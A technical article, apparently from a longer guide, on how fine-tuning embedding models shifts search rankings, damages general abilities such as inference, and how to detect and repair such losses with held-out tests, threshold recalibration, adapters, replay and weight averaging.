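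As shown earlier, rotating the whole space can produce a large drift without changing any search results, as long as the queries and documents rotate together. But a drift of only 0.02, an angle of about 11°, can change the ranking. If a query and a document have a similarity of 0.70 and only the document moves by that much, their new similarity could be anywhere between 0.54 and 0.83. If the top ten results all have similarities between 0.70 and 0.75, the document could move to first place or fall out of the top ten.

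How much a text's similarity to a query changes depends on the direction in which the text moves. With 1,024 dimensions, a movement of 11° in a random direction would almost certainly leave the similarity between 0.67 and 0.70. But training pushes many texts along the same few directions, so the results will change for a query that lies along one of them.

### What to run

Both models should go through three kinds of test:

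- the task of the fine-tuning, on held-out texts
- other tasks that a general embedding model should handle, such as sorting texts by topic or matching human ratings of similarity
- the search, clustering or recommendation that the embeddings will serve, with separate scores for each kind of text

Each model needs its own index, thresholds and newly trained classifier, or the test will favour the base model. For search, the usual score is recall@10, the share of a query's relevant documents that appear among the first ten results. For clustering, each model's clusters can be compared with known labels.

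*RAGAL* (Mușetoiu, 2026) describes what happens without the separate scores. A Romanian government agency wanted to search its support tickets and internal documents, so Mușetoiu fine-tuned the embedding model bge-m3 on 4,835 pairs of problems and solutions from the tickets.

| Test | Base model | Tuned on tickets | Tuned on tickets and documents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tickets, recall@10 | 0.663 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
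| Documents, recall@10 | 0.881 | 0.849 | 0.881 |
| Documents, recall@1 | 0.484 | 0.421 | 0.500 |

After fine-tuning, search got much better for tickets but worse for documents. The decline didn't show up in the training curves or in casual use, and Mușetoiu found it only after building a test set for documents. Documents made up 3% of the passages in the index, so a test on randomly chosen passages would have been almost entirely about tickets.

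The document test had only 126 questions, however, and the fall in recall@10 amounts to four of them. When both models answer the same $n$ questions and a share $p$ of the results change in either direction, the standard error of the difference is roughly

$$\sqrt{p/n}$$

If fine-tuning changed the results on 10% of the 125 questions, the standard error of the difference in scores is about 2.8 points. The observed fall of 3.2 points, or four questions, could therefore easily be chance. Measuring the difference to within 2 points either way, with 95% confidence, would take about 960 questions.

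A public benchmark can't replace such a test. On the agency's tickets, the small Qwen3 embedding model had a recall@10 of 0.580 and EmbeddingGemma had 0.627, both below the older bge-m3.

### FOF-80M, a model trained to follow facts

A fine-tuned model can lose far more than this while improving at its own task. The clearest recent case is FOF-80M (November 2026), which Adeola trained on faithful rewrites and altered copies like those in the earlier magnesium and beryllium example. The aim was to make the embeddings depend on a passage's facts and not on its style. The 83,263 original passages came from encyclopedia articles, scientific abstracts, short stories and logic exercises, and a language model wrote a faithful rewrite and an altered copy of each. Adeola fine-tuned all 80 million parameters of the base model.

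| Test | Base model | FOF-80M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewrite closer than altered copy | 0.42% | 29.37% |
| Mean similarity of the same content in different styles | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Silhouette, with each source text as a class | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Retrieval precision across styles | 98.8% | 88.4% |
| Accuracy on three-way inference | 71.1% | 52.9% |
| Correlation with human ratings of summary consistency | 0.21 | 0.02 |

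The first three rows suggest limited success. The comparison shifted in the intended direction in 98.5% of the test cases, and the rewrite's average lead over the altered copy rose from −0.165 to +0.033. But the altered copy was still closer in 71% of cases. The overall average is positive because the rewrite's average lead where it won must have been more than 2.4 times the copy's average lead where the rewrite lost. The overall average alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the model now usually places the rewrite closer.

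The retrieval test used a collection of texts that each existed in several styles, and checked how many of each text's nearest neighbours were versions of the same source. The share of wrong results rose from 1.2% to 11.6%. In an easier test, the model only had to rank a restyled version above a text with different content, and accuracy barely fell, from 99.9% to 98.9%. A search engine has thousands of wrong candidates for every query, and a single one that is slightly too close can cause an error. A test with a small pool of candidates can therefore miss most of the damage.

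The task in SNLI, the inference test, is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Adeola trained a new classifier on each model's embeddings, so an outdated threshold can't explain the fall in accuracy. Even without the neutral pairs, accuracy fell from 87% to 70%.

Adeola attributes this to the model penalising omissions. A sentence about a person in an orange shirt reaching up implies that a person is reaching up, even though the second sentence omits the shirt. The rewrites in the training data were supposed to keep every fact, so the training data had no examples of a faithful text that said less than the original, as a good summary does. Human experts gave one summary of a football report full marks for consistency, but its similarity to the report fell from 0.91 to 0.45 after fine-tuning.

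Omission can't be the whole explanation, though. A faithful summary of another match report also left out background, and its similarity rose from 0.54 to 0.94. A garbled summary named the right players but made false claims about one of them, and its similarity rose from 0.41 to 0.89, perhaps because the names matched. Adeola picked these examples from cases where the two models disagreed strongly, so they are little evidence of how common each error is. The base model's correlation of 0.21 was already too weak to rely on for checking summaries.

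The study covers one base model and has no control runs, so it can't show which part of the training caused the harm. A useful control would be a second model trained on the rewrites alone, without the altered copies as explicit negatives. If its performance on inference dropped as much, the altered copies would not be the cause.

### Which signs could have warned of it

The plainest warning was that texts with different meanings had become much more alike. Contradictory sentence pairs in SNLI went from an average similarity of 0.30 to 0.80. Something similar seems to have happened in the style collection. When an item's silhouette is positive, the formula given earlier reduces to $1-a/b$, with $b$ the distance to the nearest other class. Putting the published averages into it, and assuming cosine distance, gives

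$$b_{\text{base}}\approx\frac{1-0.79}{1-0.68}\approx0.66,\qquad b_{\text{FOF}}\approx\frac{1-0.96}{1-0.71}\approx0.15$$

A text's similarity to the nearest other source rose from roughly 0.34 to 0.85. Versions of the same text had moved closer together, but so had different texts. The silhouette score still improved because it compares average distances, whereas retrieval depends on the closest wrong text.

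High similarity between unrelated texts isn't harmful in itself. Shrinking every distance by the same factor would leave all the rankings unchanged, but it would narrow the similarity gap between pairs where one sentence implied the other and contradictory pairs. That gap shrank from 0.22 to 0.08 after fine-tuning. Measured by cosine distance, however, contradictory pairs were 1.5 times as far apart as implied pairs before fine-tuning and 1.8 times as far apart afterwards, so by this ratio the separation improved. Detecting a loss of separation would require measuring how much the two groups overlap, for example by counting how often a randomly chosen implied pair is more similar than a randomly chosen contradictory one.

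Comparing neighbour lists on texts from outside the training data would probably have been the best geometric check, since a list changes as soon as a wrong text gets close enough to enter it. A measure of isotropy might have detected the crowding, but not whether it did harm. Reading the training pairs would also have helped, because the faithful text was nearly always longer than the original, so the model may do poorly on summaries, which are usually shorter.

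### Old thresholds and stored vectors

Many systems use a fixed similarity threshold, for instance treating two texts as duplicates if they score above 0.80. Contradictory pairs would rarely have scored close to that in Adeola's base model, but their average score in FOF-80M is above it, so the same rule might treat about half of them as duplicates.

The threshold therefore has to be set again for each model. This can be done by embedding pairs that are known not to match and choosing the value that only 1% of them exceed. With 1,000 such pairs, only ten exceed it, so the true false-match rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The pairs should resemble the difficult ones in the application, because random pairs are too easy to tell apart.

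A bigger problem arises if a company with millions of documents keeps its old index and embeds only the new queries with the fine-tuned model. In the six-word example, the fine-tuned model puts "great" at 8°. The nearest word in an index of base vectors is "bad", at 10°, followed by "good", at 0°. "Great" itself is stored at 40° and comes third.

One proposed solution is an adapter that translates new queries into the old space. Unlike a low-rank adapter, it leaves the model unchanged. The simplest kind is the best-fitting rotation, as in Procrustes alignment. Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, fitted several kinds on 20,000 documents embedded with both an old and a new model. On text, these recovered 95% to 99% of the new model's recall@10. Without an adapter the figure was 59% to 72%, which seems too high, because the two models were trained separately and their vectors differ in length.

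*When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is the wrong comparison. The old model can keep serving its own index, so an adapter is only worth using if it beats the old model. In one example, the old model had a recall@10 of 0.8335 and the new one 0.8805, so an adapter would need 94.7% of the new model's recall to match the old model. The rotation reached 47%, and the best of five kinds of adapter reached 64%. Across 15 pairs of models, adapters beat the old model only in the upgrade from the smallest Qwen3 embedding model to the largest, and then by at most 0.0044.

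The 95% and 47% results differ partly because the two studies scored success differently. Vejendla used documents as queries and counted the new model's nearest neighbours as the right answers. Zhao and colleagues' text tests used real search queries and passages that people had marked as relevant. None of these model pairs was a base model and its fine-tuned version. Such a pair starts from the same weights, so translating between the two should be easier. Even then, the fair test is whether the adapter beats the base model searching its own index.

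Another option is to retrieve 25 or 50 candidates for each query with the old index and rank them with the new model, embedding documents as they come up. In the same example, this came within 0.0023 of the new model's recall after re-embedding about a quarter of the collection. But as Zhao and colleagues point out, this only postpones the re-embedding, since the old index can't be switched off until every document has a new vector.

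Changing the embeddings also affects classifiers and ranking models that take the old vectors as input. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) reports that retraining these models can make an embedding change take months or even quarters. It instead uses a linear map from the new embeddings back to the previous version, which matched the old results in live tests. The map keeps existing systems running, though it may not give them much of the new model's benefit.

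### Which measures predict behaviour

A similarity score that showed how much a model's behaviour had changed would save a lot of testing. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, checked whether similarity scores do this for BERT models. In one experiment, they deleted the weakest directions of BERT's last layer, a few at a time, and tracked how well a linear classifier could still predict sentiment from the rest. They counted a measure as detecting the damage once its score exceeded the normal difference between two models trained with different seeds.

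| Measure | Directions deleted before it noticed | Sentiment accuracy by then (80% at the start) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Distance after best rotation | about 85% | 70% |
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |

PWCCA, an older measure, matches directions between two models and mostly ignores how strongly each model uses them. CKA did worst because a few strong directions dominate its score. Chance accuracy was 50%, so CKA did not detect the change until more than half of the usable sentiment information was lost.

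They also correlated each measure with differences in accuracy across large sets of models. When the models differed in layer or in the number of deleted directions, the rank correlations were mostly between 0.75 and 0.9. For 100 BERT models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed, the correlation with accuracy on an unfamiliar kind of sentence pair was 0.55 for the distance after rotation and 0.46 for CKA, which is respectable given that the measures were computed only on familiar text. But when both the original training and the fine-tuning varied, the correlations were much weaker on the tests most relevant to checking a sentiment model, at most 0.24 for antonyms and 0.12 for numbers.

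These figures may also overstate how well the measures work for fine-tuning. Ding and colleagues always compared the other models with the most accurate one, so a greater distance could only correspond to lower accuracy. After fine-tuning, a large distance may just as well mean an improvement.

A measure of neighbours has had more success. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues, 2026) studied 25 current embedding models using paired texts, such as a sentence and its translation. It measured how closely the neighbours of one text match those of its partner. This overlap is high when a single model arranges both halves of the pairs in the same way, unlike the overlap used earlier, which compares a base model with a fine-tuned one and is high when little has changed.

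| Task | Rank correlation with benchmark score |
| --- | --- |
| Matching translations (10 languages) | 0.89 to 0.97 |
| Finding the answer to a science question | 0.89 |
| Finding answers in FAQ pages (13 languages) | 0.62 to 0.95 |
| Rating summaries | 0.64 |
| Telling implied from contradictory sentences (4 languages) | −0.23 to 0.39 |

The high correlations come partly from comparing very different models. Some were made only for English, so they will naturally do badly on both the overlap and the score when the task is in Finnish. Two versions of one model differ much less, so the correlation between them could be far weaker. Matching neighbours is also almost the same as the translation task itself. And the measure failed on inference, one of the tasks where FOF-80M lost most. Measuring the overlap for both models on a few hundred real queries and their correct results still takes little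 compute, and a fall in overlap after fine-tuning would be a good reason to run a full search test.

Luisto and colleagues did compare models before and after training. They trained a Finnish BERT further on several collections of text, without labels, and then measured how much better a simple classifier worked on the new embeddings of nine labelled datasets. The amount of change in the later layers, which supply the embeddings, didn't correlate strongly with the improvement. Legal texts changed least by CKA, yet the classifier's shortfall from a perfect score shrank by 13%, the second-largest reduction of the nine. (In absolute terms the gain was only 0.7 points, because the score was already high.)

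Larger changes in the early layers and a more even spread of the vectors correlated with larger gains. But this may be chance, because the study compared many features across only nine datasets.

Scores like these may also be predictive only within one kind of text. Zhao and colleagues found that CKA correlated at 0.75 with the quality of their rotation adapters across ten pairs of models tested on web passages. When they added the pairs tested on program code, the correlation fell to −0.19. For now, geometric measures are more useful for deciding which texts to test than for predicting the result.

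### Losing general ability

Fine-tuning can cause a model to lose earlier abilities, which machine-learning researchers call catastrophic forgetting, without large changes to the embeddings of unfamiliar inputs. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) showed this with image classifiers in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They compared full fine-tuning with training only a classifier head on a frozen model. Full fine-tuning gave higher average accuracy on familiar images (85% against 83%) but lower accuracy on unfamiliar ones (59% against 66%), such as photographs for a model trained on sketches. In the dataset where they measured movement, the vectors of unfamiliar images moved slightly less than those of familiar ones (0.0167 against 0.0188).

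A tiny model shows how this can happen. Let an input have two parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and let the right answer be $x_1+x_2$. The model computes

$$v\,(b_1x_1+b_2x_2)$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ stand for the pretrained network and $v$ for the head. The pretraining was perfect, so $b_1=b_2=1$. In all the training examples $x_2$ is zero. Training only the head from zero gives $v=1$, which is right for every input. Full fine-tuning changes $v$ and $b_1$ together in small steps, and the calculus of those steps keeps $b_1^2-v^2$ at its starting value of 1. It stops when $vb_1=1$, at $v=0.79$ and $b_1=1.27$. The training examples are now correct, but an input with $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$ gets 0.79 instead of 1. Its internal representation, $b_2x_2$, hasn't moved at all. The error arises because the head has adapted to familiar inputs whose representations did move.

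One fix is to train the head first and then fine-tune everything. In the tiny model, fine-tuning would then have nothing left to change. In the real experiments, this gave 86% accuracy on familiar images and 69% on unfamiliar ones, better than either method alone. The fix helps only if the training uses a head, but a similar mismatch could occur in search after contrastive training. If the queries resemble the training texts and the documents don't, training would have moved the query embeddings much more than the document embeddings.

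Fine-tuning can cause much larger losses in a language model that can generate text. *GRACE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained four such models with a contrastive loss. Their average scores on MTEB, the embedding benchmark, rose by 8 to 13 points, but all four scored 0.0 on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, reasoning and programming. Before training, the largest had solved 76% of the mathematics problems.

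The models that scored exactly zero had probably stopped producing readable answers, though they may have kept much of their knowledge. One of the tests, MMLU, is multiple choice with four options, so a model that had forgotten every fact but still named a letter would get about 25%. Sun and colleagues avoided the problem by having the model write an explanation of each text and then embedding the explanation. They rewarded explanations that brought the embeddings of matching texts closer together. General scores stayed within half a point of the original, and the embeddings were slightly better than with the contrastive loss. This method is slower, because the model has to write hundreds of words before it can embed each text.

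*Industrial-Instruction* (2026) runs MMLU before and after fine-tuning to check for forgetting, which makes sense for a model that answers questions. The equivalent for an embedding model is a set of search and classification tasks from outside the training domain.

### Remedies, and how to check them

The most common remedy is replay, which mixes other data into the training. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes it as the most widely adopted defence for language models, and cites a study in which it even improved performance on the target task. Mușetoiu also used replay for the repair. A local language model wrote questions about the internal documents, and Mușetoiu added 1,962 of them to the ticket pairs for a second round of training. Document search returned to the base model's level or above, and ticket search kept its gains.

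The repair may look better than it is, because the test questions came from the same language model as the new training questions. Mușetoiu still considers the comparison between models valid. That seems right for the base model and the first version, since neither had trained on such questions, but the second version had, which gave it an advantage. Testing the models on a few dozen questions written by staff would show whether the repair is as good as it looks.

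A low-rank adapter is another option. According to *Industrial-Instruction*, adapters usually learn the target task less well than full fine-tuning but keep more of the model's performance outside that task. Forgetting can still happen, and *When Synthetic Data Hurts* (2026) discusses it in search models trained with low-rank adapters, including the smallest Qwen3 embedding model.

It is also possible to average the weights of the two models:

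$$W_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,W_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,W_{\text{ft}}$$

With a low-rank adapter, the interpolated weights are $W_{\text{base}}+\alpha BA$, so trying several values of $\alpha$ requires no further training. Kumar and colleagues mention a study in which averaging an image model with its fine-tuned version eased the trade-off between familiar and unfamiliar images. For a sentiment model, one could try $\alpha$ values of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and plot accuracy on reviews against recall on other texts. Each value produces a different embedding model, which needs its own thresholds and index.

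Sometimes the best remedy is to keep both models and use the fine-tuned one for sentiment and the base model for search. This takes extra storage and computing time but leaves search unchanged.

To check that a repair worked, it helps to decide beforehand how much loss is acceptable, say 2 points of recall on each kind of text. The base, fine-tuned and repaired models are then tested on the same questions, and the repair passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for its loss relative to the base model is below the limit. Finding no statistically significant loss isn't enough, because a test with 126 questions would miss most real losses. The final test needs questions that weren't used to choose $\alpha$ or the mix of data, and the repair should hold with more than one training seed. The target task needs retesting as well, because a model that learned almost nothing from fine-tuning would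 also show little forgetting.
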